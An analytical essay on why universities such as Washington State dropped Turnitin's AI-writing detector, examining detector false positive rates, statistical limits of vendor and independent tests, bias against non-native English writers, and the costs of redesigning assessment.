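A small error rate can produce many accusations. In autumn 2024, Washington State University used Turnitin to analyse 148,547 assessments. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to instructors, vice provost Bill Davis calculates that even a 1% false positive rate would mean almost 1,485 false flags that term (Davis, 2026). He announced on 11 February that the university had cancelled its contract for Turnitin's detector.

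The memo applies the 1% rate to every assessment, as if people had written them all. If AI had written a tenth of them, the same rate would give about 1,337 false flags. The rate itself matters far more. Davis attributes a rate of 1–2% to Turnitin and assumes the lower figure; the university did not measure it. At 2% the total would be about 2,970, and at the 0.01% that Pangram advertises it would be about 15. The calculation is therefore a reason to distrust a detector with a 1% error rate, but it doesn't justify distrusting every detector. It also counts only flags, and the memo doesn't say how many led to accusations.

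According to the memo, 33% of hearing-board cases about AI use in 2023–2025 ended in "not responsible" because a detector report was the only evidence. This figure is more informative because it concerns real cases. Under Washington State University's published procedure, the boards hear appeals against instructors' findings. If they did so throughout the period, an instructor had found against a student based on a detector score alone in a third of these appeals.

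The memo does not give the number of cases behind the percentage, and a finding of "not responsible" doesn't mean the student used no AI. The figure also excludes students who accepted the instructor's decision, some of whom may have faced equally thin evidence.

Davis writes that the university will "continue" its policy against cases supported only by a detector. If that policy already applied in 2023–2025, instructors often ignored it, and it protected only students who appealed. This is probably the memo's best evidence against using scores to open inquiries, since it shows how the compromise can fail in practice.

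A post in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* draws the opposite conclusion. The writer, relaying several colleagues' concerns, objects that the memo justifies the cancellation largely by citing a use of the software that the university had already prohibited. Some instructors had found a score useful as a reason to compare a submission with the student's earlier writing. The hearing-board figure doesn't measure how often they did this well, because cases that instructors investigated and dropped never reach a board.

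The post also complains that the university withdrew the software mid-semester without warning instructors or involving the Faculty Senate. It asks how the university collected its evidence of students' "growing distress and anger" and what would replace the detector in online and writing-heavy courses. The published response explains that the subscription was due for renewal, which gave the university a chance to drop the feature, and concedes that instructors would have benefited from more notice.

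Another reason Davis gives is that instructors could see the detector's report but students could not, so students had no chance to raise a problem first. The university could have solved this by showing students their scores, but that would also have let dishonest students revise until they passed.

The cancellation still left room for detector scores. The memo says the university does not endorse any detector, but the only use it forbids is relying on one alone. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* similarly says the board expects no single piece of AI evidence to stand by itself. Under that wording, an instructor could still submit another product's score alongside other evidence.

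### Other universities' reasons

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimates that a 1% false-positive rate would have produced around 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022. It also objects that Turnitin introduced the feature with less than 24 hours' notice, no way to disable it at the time and no explanation of how it worked. Vanderbilt was also concerned about giving student work to companies with unknown privacy policies, so switching to a competitor would not have satisfied it.

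The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) relies partly on the university's own tests, in which the detector more than once labelled human writing 100% AI-generated. Waterloo doesn't report how many texts it tested, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The university also mentions bias against students whose first language is not English and the expense of paying in US dollars.

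Curtin University in Australia disabled Turnitin's AI-detection feature on 1 January 2026. The university's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) describes the change as a way of "fostering trust and clarity" and does not mention error rates. Its *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026* (2026) also forbids staff to use third-party detectors. Without such a rule, an instructor who loses access to Turnitin's score can paste the essay into a free online detector, which may be less accurate and less private.

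### Unequal errors, easy evasion and suspicion

*The perfect storm* (2026), a report by Britain's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education, warns that international and neurodivergent students are disproportionately at risk of being wrongly accused. Students who know how to disguise AI text can often get it past a detector, so Webb-Davies expects detectors to catch only those "using AI badly". The strength of both arguments depends on the detector, and Mount Royal University supports them mainly with tests published in 2023 and 2024.

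Suspicion can do harm even when nobody is charged. In training sessions at Oxford, Webb-Davies has heard students wonder whether a sentence is "too perfect" and whether they should make it worse. A colleague who is neurodivergent and not a native English speaker had used ChatGPT for two years to learn academic phrasing. An essay the colleague wrote before then scored 0% on the detector Winston AI. As the colleague's English improved, essays the colleague wrote without AI scored higher, until the detector flagged one. This is one person's experience with one product, but it shows how a student could be penalised because their English improved.

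Switching off a detector won't necessarily restore trust, because students also suspect one another. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) reports that many students were frustrated that their institutions seemed unable to tell human work from AI work. Honest students who believe their classmates are cheating may not find it reassuring that their institution has no detector.

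### Assessment in two lanes

The proposed replacement is to design assessment so that a degree no longer depends on knowing who wrote an essay at home. The University of Sydney, which never gave its staff AI detectors, divides tasks into two lanes. "Secure" tasks are supervised and verify that students have learned what the degree requires. In "open" tasks students may use AI if they acknowledge it, and staff may not ban it. In its guidance, the university tells markers to grade the quality of open work and "resist instincts" about how a student produced it.

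Curtin University has adopted the same scheme. Its secure lane includes exams, oral assessments, practical demonstrations and work placements, and its open lane includes essays, reports and portfolios. The guide advises staff against prohibiting AI in open tasks because they cannot reliably detect its use. Sydney still requires students to acknowledge AI use, although it has no dependable way to discover when they don't. But a student who hides AI use gains less if the important decisions depend on supervised work.

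How much an AI-written essay can help a student pass depends on how the marks combine. Suppose an open essay counts for 60% of a course and a supervised exam for 40%. A student who scores 75 with an AI-written essay and 30 in the exam finishes with 57, and passes if the pass mark is 50. To prevent this, the university has to make students pass the exam as well as the course overall.

Oral defence can connect open and supervised assessment. A student writes an essay with whatever tools they like and then explains its argument to an examiner. When every student has to do this, being asked to defend an essay no longer implies an accusation of misconduct.

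England's university regulator, the Office for Students, now also favours secure assessment. For *Making AI work for students* (2026), it and Advance HE, an organisation that supports university teaching, spoke to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions between June and September. The report concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge the task is meant to test. It also finds that detectors do not identify AI use consistently, and that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed their AI policy. It states that secure assessments will "often be the most effective".

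The project gathered opinions and experiences and drew on existing literature where useful. It is good evidence of the difficulties universities face, but it did not measure any detector's error rate. In *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, Rust (2026) warns against reading the regulator's advice as an instruction to scrap coursework and return to traditional exams. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for the two organisations, cite the University of Bath's two-lane model as an example of a more resilient approach.

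### What redesign costs

Removing a detector without changing the assignments may make matters worse, because a university that still bans AI has to enforce the ban another way. Jisc (2025), which advises British colleges and universities on technology, observes that opinion has moved decisively against automated detection, leaving many assignments dependent solely on human detection. Untrained readers are bad at recognizing AI text. When Vanderbilt disabled its detector, it advised instructors to compare suspicious work with the student's earlier style, a method that Bassett and colleagues reject as open to confirmation bias.

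Redesigning assessments takes staff time, though how much depends on what the new task replaces. Melbourne pays tutors for 30 minutes of marking per essay, and at that rate 400 essays take 200 hours. Giving each of the same students a 15-minute oral examination with two examiners also takes 200 staff hours, plus the time needed to arrange rooms and reschedule absent students. The workload is therefore similar if the examination replaces the essay, but it doubles if students defend an essay that staff also mark. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, reports that most of the university leaders attempting such changes have little money to invest and no clear plan to follow.

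A quick return to exams and interviews could also exclude disabled students. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that oral examinations will penalise students who stammer if examiners mark fluency instead of understanding. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, explains that British universities have a legal duty to anticipate disabled students' needs. The duty doesn't require them to lower a genuine standard of competence, but it does cover how they test it. In a case brought after the death of Natasha Abrahart, a physics student, the University of Bristol argued that its oral assessments were such a standard. The County Court disagreed, and the High Court upheld its finding in 2024.

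Morgan thinks detectors and blunt bans can frighten disabled students away from AI tools that legitimately help them organise their ideas, and he presents Sydney's scheme as a better model. A university can meet much of his objection by offering a choice of secure formats when a course tests knowledge rather than speaking or speed, though this adds to the cost.

In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026), who sells software for assessing drafts, wants universities to keep long essays and assess both the drafts and the final paper, partly because oral examinations favour people who think and speak quickly. He believes a paraphrasing tool cannot fake the history of an argument, but other AI tools can fabricate drafts. Assessing drafts would therefore preserve the benefits of extended writing without guaranteeing that students did the work themselves.

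Online courses have fewer ways to supervise students. A study from The Open University, which specialises in distance learning, also concludes that detection is not feasible. It recommends questions that AI answers less well, such as role-play or reflection on specific experiences at work. These may be better assignments anyway, but later models may answer them well. Oral examinations by video are harder to prepare for with AI alone, although an examiner cannot see everything on the student's desk.

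Publishers can't supervise writing the way universities can. A journal can ask authors to explain a paper, as Nihar Shah did, but no publisher can watch a novelist write 100,000 words. An editor can reject a weak manuscript without deciding how it was written, but that doesn't help with a good manuscript whose copyright is in doubt. The case for dropping detectors is therefore much stronger for universities, which can change the task, than for publishers, which mostly can't.

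### How to tell whether withdrawal helped

Washington State could start by publishing the number of AI allegations, the evidence behind each and the outcomes of appeals, for several years before and after February 2026. If fewer students had to appeal unsupported findings, withdrawal would have achieved one of its aims. If allegations continued at the same rate and instructors now relied on impressions of style, the university would have replaced one kind of weak evidence with another. A fall in allegations alone could mean either fewer false accusations or more undetected cheating.

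Researchers could distinguish the two by submitting AI-written answers among real ones, as in the British blind test, before and after a university withdraws its detector. They could also compare the same students' marks in supervised and unsupervised work. If the gap between those marks grew faster after withdrawal than at similar universities that kept their detectors, that would suggest the software had deterred some cheating. Researchers could also run an accurate detector on anonymous essays and correct the number flagged for its known error rates, without linking any score to a student.

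Such comparisons are harder when a university switches off its detector and redesigns its assessments in the same year, because either change could explain the result. Making the changes a year apart would separate their effects, but if the university switched off the detector first, markers would spend that year with the old assignments and only their own judgment to rely on.

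## How often detectors flag human writing

Washington State University assumed a false positive rate of 1% when it stopped using Turnitin's detector, while Pangram reports 0.0041% for its newest detector. A dean has good reason to keep detector scores out of disciplinary decisions at the first rate, but could at least consider acting on them at the second. The two figures are compatible because they describe different products, years and kinds of text.

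### The first detectors

In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tried an early detector on passages she had written for her 2019 book. It reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had generated one of them, according to NPR, though the book may have been in the training data of the model behind the detector.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a detector in January 2023. In OpenAI's tests on a set of difficult English texts, the detector labelled 9% of the human-written texts as likely AI-written and caught only 26% of the AI-written ones. At those rates, if AI wrote a tenth of the essays at a university, about three in four of the flagged essays would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

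In 2023, Turnitin published a false positive rate of about 4% for single sentences, in addition to its rate of under 1% for documents, THE Journal reports. Just over half of the wrongly flagged sentences were directly next to AI writing, and only 10% were not near any. Most of these errors therefore came from misplacing the boundary between human and AI writing in mixed documents. A student allowed to use AI for one paragraph risked having their own sentences on either side of it flagged. The sentence-level rate was probably well below 4% for students who used no AI.

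Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, tested twelve free detectors and two commercial ones. None reached 80% accuracy, and false positive rates ran as high as 50%. But the test used only nine documents of each kind, and the eighteen that counted as human included nine translated into English by software. A single wrong flag therefore raised a detector's false positive rate by more than five percentage points. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) still cites these figures to argue that universities shouldn't treat AI use as detectable misconduct. The figures gave teachers good reason to be wary of free detectors in 2023, but they don't show how accurate a detector released three years later is.

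By early 2024, AI-text detectors already differed widely in how often they flagged human writing. Pangram's *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection*, by Emi and Spero, gives the company's classifier a false positive rate of 0.19%, which can't have been more than three texts in a benchmark of 1,976 documents. In the same comparison, which Pangram ran itself, GPTZero's rate was about three times as high, and Originality's was 9.24%, nearly fifty times Pangram's. The essayist Freddie deBoer applied the same 0.19% rate, by then two years old, to his own posts in July 2026.

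### What a result of zero can prove

Most recent tests of the leading detectors find no false positives, usually in a few hundred human texts. When a test finds none in n texts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, provided the sample is large and the errors are independent. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Pangram 3.3.2 flagged none of 495 human passages, which gives an upper limit of about 0.6%.

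The table shows the same calculation for other tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) drew its human texts from RAID, a public benchmark for detectors. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher tested responses that his students had written before ChatGPT. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) tested old posts and comments from LessWrong, deliberately choosing passages likely to be flagged. LessWrong is an online forum that relies on Pangram to enforce its AI policy. The web pages in the table come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

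| Human texts | Detector | Flagged | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 graduate theses | Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks, Pangram | 0 | 7% |
| 200 benchmark texts | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 | 1.5% |
| 278 student responses | Pangram | 0 | 1.1% |
| 306 research abstracts | Pangram 3.2, GPTZero | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,226 forum passages | Pangram | 0 | 0.24% |
| 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 | 0.03% |

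A study published in June 2026 in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* compared four detectors on 160 academic papers. Forty were theses written by people, forty were AI-generated, and the rest combined the two. No detector labelled more than 5% of any human-written thesis as AI, although Turnitin marked three of them with an asterisk, which it uses for scores under 20%.

Three of these four perfect records mean little, because the same detectors also failed to flag the AI papers, which the researchers had produced with the Deep Research mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPTZero and Copyleaks labelled only about 14% of the papers' text as AI on average, and Turnitin gave 21 papers a score of 0% and the other 19 an asterisk. Pangram labelled 86% on average. A university that looked only at the results for human theses would have rated all four detectors equally good.

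### Abstracts from before and after ChatGPT

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, with a threshold of 0.50, on published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%.

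The researchers warn that the later flags aren't confirmed false positives, because some authors may have used AI. Yet in an appendix they call these rates "inconsistent with sub-1% false-positive marketing". The rates would contradict the marketing only if enough of the flags were wrong, and the study doesn't show that any were.

Karr and colleagues also conclude that detectors treat academic fields unevenly. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology ones, and scores were higher for texts with many long or academic words. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from the earlier period. If Pangram misclassified a quarter of human writing in those fields, it would almost certainly have flagged some of them. Theologians may now use AI more than chemists do, or their unaided style may have changed greatly in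 ten years; the first seems more likely. The link with long words is also weak evidence, because the researchers calculated it on original abstracts and AI rewrites together, so it may show only that AI adds long words.

### Five essays per applicant

Old university applications are closer to what an institution would check. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* uses applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The table shows results for the three admissions cycles from 2020 to 2022. The last deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers assume that almost no applicants had used it.

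| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero 3.9: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero 3.9: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram 3.1: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram 3.1: "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

An admissions office that acted only on Pangram's "AI" label would have wrongly suspected at most one applicant in 200 in any of these years. If it had also acted on the "Mixed" label, it would have wrongly suspected about one in eight in the worst year.

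A rough comparison of the two columns also suggests that errors did not cluster heavily on the same writers. Each applicant wrote five essays, so an error rate of 2.8% per essay would have affected about 13% of applicants if errors were independent. The actual figure was 11.9%, so few applicants can have had several essays flagged. This is reassuring for application essays, but the data cover only five short pieces per person, all written for the same purpose.

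### Pangram's figure of 0.0041%

Pangram's technical report on version 4 claims that the detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of AI texts, according to Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* adds that the first figure comes from a million English samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. That makes about 41 false positives. Pangram's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0032% to 0.0050%. (Forty-one errors in a million would ordinarily give a slightly wider interval, up to about 0.0056%.)

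The 20,100 web pages in the table provide an independent check of Pangram's claimed rate on similar material. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain 0.8 false positives on average, and two or more about one time in five. The researchers found two flags, which is consistent with the claim but also with a rate several times higher.

The 0.0041% false positive rate is good evidence that Pangram 4 very rarely flags ordinary English web prose, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more as an estimate for a nursing course or a poetry prize. The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error among web texts, not for the difference between a web page and a student's lab report, or for a university that runs short answers through the detector.

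### Why honest tests disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from real improvement. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that version 4 makes 14 times fewer false positives than its predecessor, which would put the older version's false positive rate at about 0.06%. The 0.19% from 2024 and the 0.0041% from 2026 come from tests on different texts, so the 46-fold difference between them isn't a reliable measure of Pangram's improvement.

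How often a detector flags human writing depends about as much on the kind of writing as on the detector's version. Pangram's card for version 3.1, a document that describes the model and its test results, gives a false positive rate of 0.03% for academic writing and 3.50% for poetry. Pangram's German copy of the card gives 0.01% and 0.52%. The poetry rates differ almost sevenfold, possibly because Pangram revised the test or changed what it counted as an error between the two copies. In both copies, the rate is far higher for poetry than for academic writing.

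Short texts give a detector less evidence. Turnitin raised its minimum length for this reason, and Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR that its detector can make mistakes, particularly when there is little writing to evaluate. Jabarian and Imas found that the commercial detectors had their highest error rates on passages under 50 words.

The numerical threshold makes fairly little difference for these two products. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell from 15.8% to 14.9%, and GPTZero's share fell from 10.1% to 8.6%, because few abstracts scored between the two thresholds. How "Mixed" verdicts are treated matters more, as the admissions essays show.

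*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram 2 had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human, with "mixed" results counted as AI. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. If Pangram was right about all 108, GPTZero missed more than a fifth of the AI articles. If GPTZero was right, more than a fifth of Pangram's AI labels were false. Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote the articles, so the comparison gives no error rate for either detector.

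Preparing a file differently can change how a detector labels it. The admissions researchers converted application documents into text, then removed headers, formatting marks and the essay questions. Removing these changed the label of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of them went from AI to non-AI. Some of those essays may have contained AI writing, but the applicants' words were the same before and after. A university that uploads essays with the question printed at the top may get a different error rate from a researcher who removes it.

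### Whether edited text counts as human

Test results also differ because people define false positives differently. Karr and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each abstract without the rest of the article and had it rewrite the abstract "to sound better and more human-like". Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

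If a university lets students polish their prose this way, every one of those flags could lead to a false accusation. If it forbids this, the flags are correct and the errors are the rewritten abstracts that the detectors missed. The paper's summary presents the rewriting as a stand-in for permitted AI help, but an appendix describes it as closer to "light generative rewriting than to grammar-only editing". The NeurIPS chairs asked a model for proofreading or light copy-editing, and Pangram flagged none of their ten passages. The two results are consistent if a model keeps most of the author's wording when correcting commas but replaces much of it when asked to make the text sound better.

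Ronacher, a programmer, accepts that Pangram has a low false positive rate but says that people who use a language model as a writing assistant will often find that Pangram labels their posts 100% AI, "even though you don’t feel like they are." Such a writer may sincerely report a false positive that a tester would count as a correct flag. An institution can resolve this disagreement only by stating in its rules how much AI rewording it allows.

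Partly AI-written essays raise the same problem within a single document. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* that, in the test of Turnitin on 81 essays, every flag on AI-generated words was caused by text from a language model. But according to Times Higher Education, the study suggests that detectors may overstate minor AI use and undercount heavier use. A university that allows a little AI text could therefore punish a student who stayed within the limit, even though the detector correctly identified some AI text.

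### Objections to the vendors' own tests

Emily Bender objects that Pangram's case studies each report only one kind of error. In one, the detector missed two of 1,000 outputs from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In another, it had no false positives in 25,996 student essays. A program that always answered "human" would get a perfect result on the essays, and one that always answered "AI" would get a perfect result on the Gemini outputs. Both case studies tested the same detector, Pangram 4, though, and no program could do well on both by always giving the same answer. Readers still need both error rates for the same kind of writing, with the same settings.

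Finding no false positives in 25,996 essays is not suspicious in itself, although Bender also distrusts perfect results. At a true rate of 0.0041%, a sample that size would produce about one false positive on average and none about a third of the time. A better reason to doubt the result is that the essays come from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection that any developer could have used for training.

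Pangram doesn't appear to have replied to Bender directly, but its model cards address part of the criticism. Pangram lists false positive rates and miss rates on the same card. It also distinguishes three kinds of test data: held-out examples from sources used in training, sources excluded entirely from training, and public benchmarks, which it warns "can be trivially trained on". By that standard, a result on a public essay collection deserves little weight unless Pangram can show that it never trained on the essays. Outsiders can't verify which sources the company excluded.

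Several independent tests share this weakness because they use public texts, including RAID and the old LessWrong posts that Ruby used. Whitcomb (2026) raises the problem in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* when he cites a test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. The forty-five scanned books avoid this problem, but they are not student work.

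Independent testing also matters because vendors have made claims they couldn't support. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against one vendor, Workado, over the accuracy it advertised for its detector.

### One essay, three verdicts

DeBoer's dispute with a reader shows how much a false positive rate depends on how much of a text is tested. Pangram flagged a 300-word section of a 5,000-word essay but cleared the essay as a whole. DeBoer then found that he could cut the section into smaller pieces that Pangram labelled human.

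If deBoer wrote the whole essay, as he says, testing it in full would produce no false positives. Testing it in 300-word sections would produce one in about seventeen, or 6%, if the other sections passed. Testing smaller pieces of the flagged section would produce none.

DeBoer calls these verdicts mutually exclusive, and they are if read as claims about who wrote the words. The result is less strange technically, because each label depends on all the text in the window. A stylistic habit might appear often enough to trigger a flag over 300 words but too rarely to trigger one in a single paragraph, and it might be diluted when the window includes neighbouring text. DeBoer also reports that he could get AI text labelled human by placing it inside human text, and human text labelled AI by placing it inside AI text.

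*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports similar trials in which Pangram 4.1 changed its label for identical sentences when their context changed. The article describes these results as exploratory and compatible with high accuracy on a large collection. That seems right, because a detector can be correct about nearly every whole document and still be unreliable on excerpts.

Pangram's high confidence in its labels for both the section and the essay is harder to defend, because at least one of those labels was wrong, whoever wrote the text. eesel AI quotes a warning in the card for Pangram 4 that its confidence level "is not a calibrated probability estimate", so a panel that takes "High" to mean the label is right 95% of the time, or any other fixed share, is misreading it.

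DeBoer found it fairly easy to write passages that Pangram would flag, but Ruby searched old forum posts for passages likely to trigger it and found none among 1,226. They may have used different versions of Pangram. It may also be much easier to produce a false positive on purpose than to come across one. An institution can protect writers from the problem deBoer found by deciding beforehand to submit only complete documents and not to test sections separately after an accusation.

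### A test on the institution's own writing

A university could measure a detector's false positive rate on its own students' writing instead of relying on rates measured on web pages or novels. Somebody other than the vendor would have to run the test, using writing whose authorship the university can vouch for, such as essays from before November 2022. The test should also include recent essays that students wrote under supervision.

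The testers would fix the detector's version and settings in advance and upload complete files as staff do, including headers, questions and reference lists. They would count "AI" and "Mixed" verdicts separately and include several essays by each student to see whether errors recur for the same student. They would also include AI-generated essays and essays with AI editing that the university allows.

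A university's test result would apply only to the version of the detector it tested. The University of Kentucky warns that detectors' effectiveness changes as new language models appear, often in less than a semester. A university would therefore need to repeat its test after each update and keep the test collection private so that no developer could train on it.

The teacher who tested his own students' responses ran a small test of this kind. He checked 278 responses from before ChatGPT and 300 later ones for about $30. At that price, the 30,000 texts needed to support a limit of 0.01% would cost about $1,600, though full essays would cost more. Finding 30,000 authenticated essays is harder, but Washington State's students submitted almost five times that many assessments in a single term.

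## Which writers are flagged more often

A detector's overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged an essay would have suspected nearly all of these writers.

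The researchers then used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. When they asked it to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell to 11.77%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose to 56.65%. Some of that rise may reflect correct detection, because ChatGPT had chosen some of the words in the simplified essays. But ChatGPT had also chosen words in the improved TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged those less often, so vocabulary must have affected the results.

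### From common words to a flag

James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Education Week (2023) that English learners may use more common words while they are still expanding their vocabulary. A language model predicts common words well, so the text has low perplexity, and a detector that relies on perplexity treats it as AI writing. If a writer replaces one token in ten with a token to which the model assigns a hundred times the probability, and the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of the passage falls by 37%.

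The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues also examined the abstracts of 1,574 accepted ICLR conference papers submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after the researchers adjusted for review ratings. The evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.035).

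Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, explains what is wrong with treating low perplexity as evidence of AI. The best test of authorship would be a ratio:

likelihood ratio = p(text | AI wrote it) / p(text | a person wrote it)

A perplexity detector estimates how likely a language model is to produce a text, but not how likely a person is to write it. Suppose a language model and a learner of English would each produce a certain plain sentence one time in a thousand. The sentence is then no evidence either way, but the detector will count it towards a flag because it uses only the model's probability. Binoculars and some similar detectors correct for this. In Smirnov's tests, three simple measures of predictability ranked formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing, but Binoculars did not.

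### What the TOEFL result leaves open

The samples were small, and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups of writers differed in setting as well as first language, since one was taking a proficiency exam and the other was doing school writing in the United States. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, criticises researchers for looking for inequality only in writers' attributes, such as language or dialect, when part of the difference may come from the conditions in which they write. Native speakers might rely on stock phrases in a timed exam too.

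Text length may also matter, since exam essays are usually only a few hundred words long. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, report that Turnitin responded to the study by running its own test, which found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, the company's recommended minimum. If that is right, a university that uses Turnitin can avoid much of the problem by not checking short answers. But the test was not independent, and its result applies only to Turnitin's own detector, which was not among the seven.

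Later writers often treat the 2023 figures as a general property of detectors. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, combines six experiments. It reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones, and concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to be falsely accused on a single submission. The experiments used different detectors, so the median doesn't describe any particular product, and a flag leads to an accusation only if somebody acts on it. Liang (2026), in the doctoral dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, presents the same 2023 results as evidence of how institutions introduce bias when they adopt detectors, although the experiment tested only detectors and involved no institutions.

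### Learners of English in newer tests

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested sixteen detectors on student essays labeled by the writer's gender, race or ethnicity, economic status and whether they were learning English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reports that essays by English learners were more likely to be classified as machine-generated. This comparison is better than the one with TOEFL essays because the essays by learners and other students came from the same collection.

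Pindrop, the security company that ran the study, says its analysis controlled for length and perplexity. This helps show whether anything besides predictability causes the errors. The adjustment is less useful to a student, who is flagged whether or not perplexity explains the error, so universities also need the unadjusted difference in false positive rates.

The companies that sell the leading detectors report no difference between native and non-native English writers. *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's classifier flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays from Liang and colleagues' 2023 study and that its training data include non-native English. With so few essays, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Liang and colleagues had also put their data online two years earlier, so any developer could have trained on it.

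Pangram 4 flagged none of the 25,996 PERSUADE 2.0 essays, all by American students, so its false positive rate was zero for English learners, students with disabilities, economically disadvantaged students and every ethnic group. GPTZero tested its version 5.0 on 10,402 PERSUADE essays and also reports no false positives. For each group in GPTZero's test, the table gives 3/n, the approximate 95% upper limit on the false positive rate when none of n essays is flagged.

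| GPTZero 5.0 on PERSUADE essays | Essays | Flagged | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 914 | 0 | 0.33% |
| Not English learners | 8,984 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Students with disabilities | 1,172 | 0 | 0.26% |

For this kind of essay, these results rule out a false positive rate anywhere near the 61% found in 2023. But the sample of learners is so much smaller than the sample of other students that a tenfold difference between their rates is still possible. Emily Bender's doubts about Pangram's perfect score apply equally to GPTZero's. GPTZero also found no false positives in five collections of learners' writing, but it tested only texts of at least 300 words, and Turnitin had found a difference between learners and other writers in shorter texts.

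### The same document before and after editing

When two groups of writers get different scores, something other than language could always be part of the cause. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each document before and after editing. They obtained 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing service, between 2018 and 2025, along with the versions that native-speaking editors returned. Just over half were academic texts, and more than a third were for university admissions. Each pair had the same author and content, so any change in the score had to come from the editing.

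Of the thirteen detectors, the table shows the five whose false positive rates on documents from before ChatGPT were far enough from 0% and 100% that they could have clearly risen or fallen.

| Detector | Method | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | token probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | token probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
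| RADAR | trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |

The same corrections made a document look more like AI writing to some detectors and less like it to others. Heavier editing generally strengthened the effect. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.032 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 for the most heavily edited fifth. (The paper also prints a second set of rates for the same years. They differ from those in the table, with MAGE falling from 21.9% to 8.9%, but all five detectors move in the same direction.)

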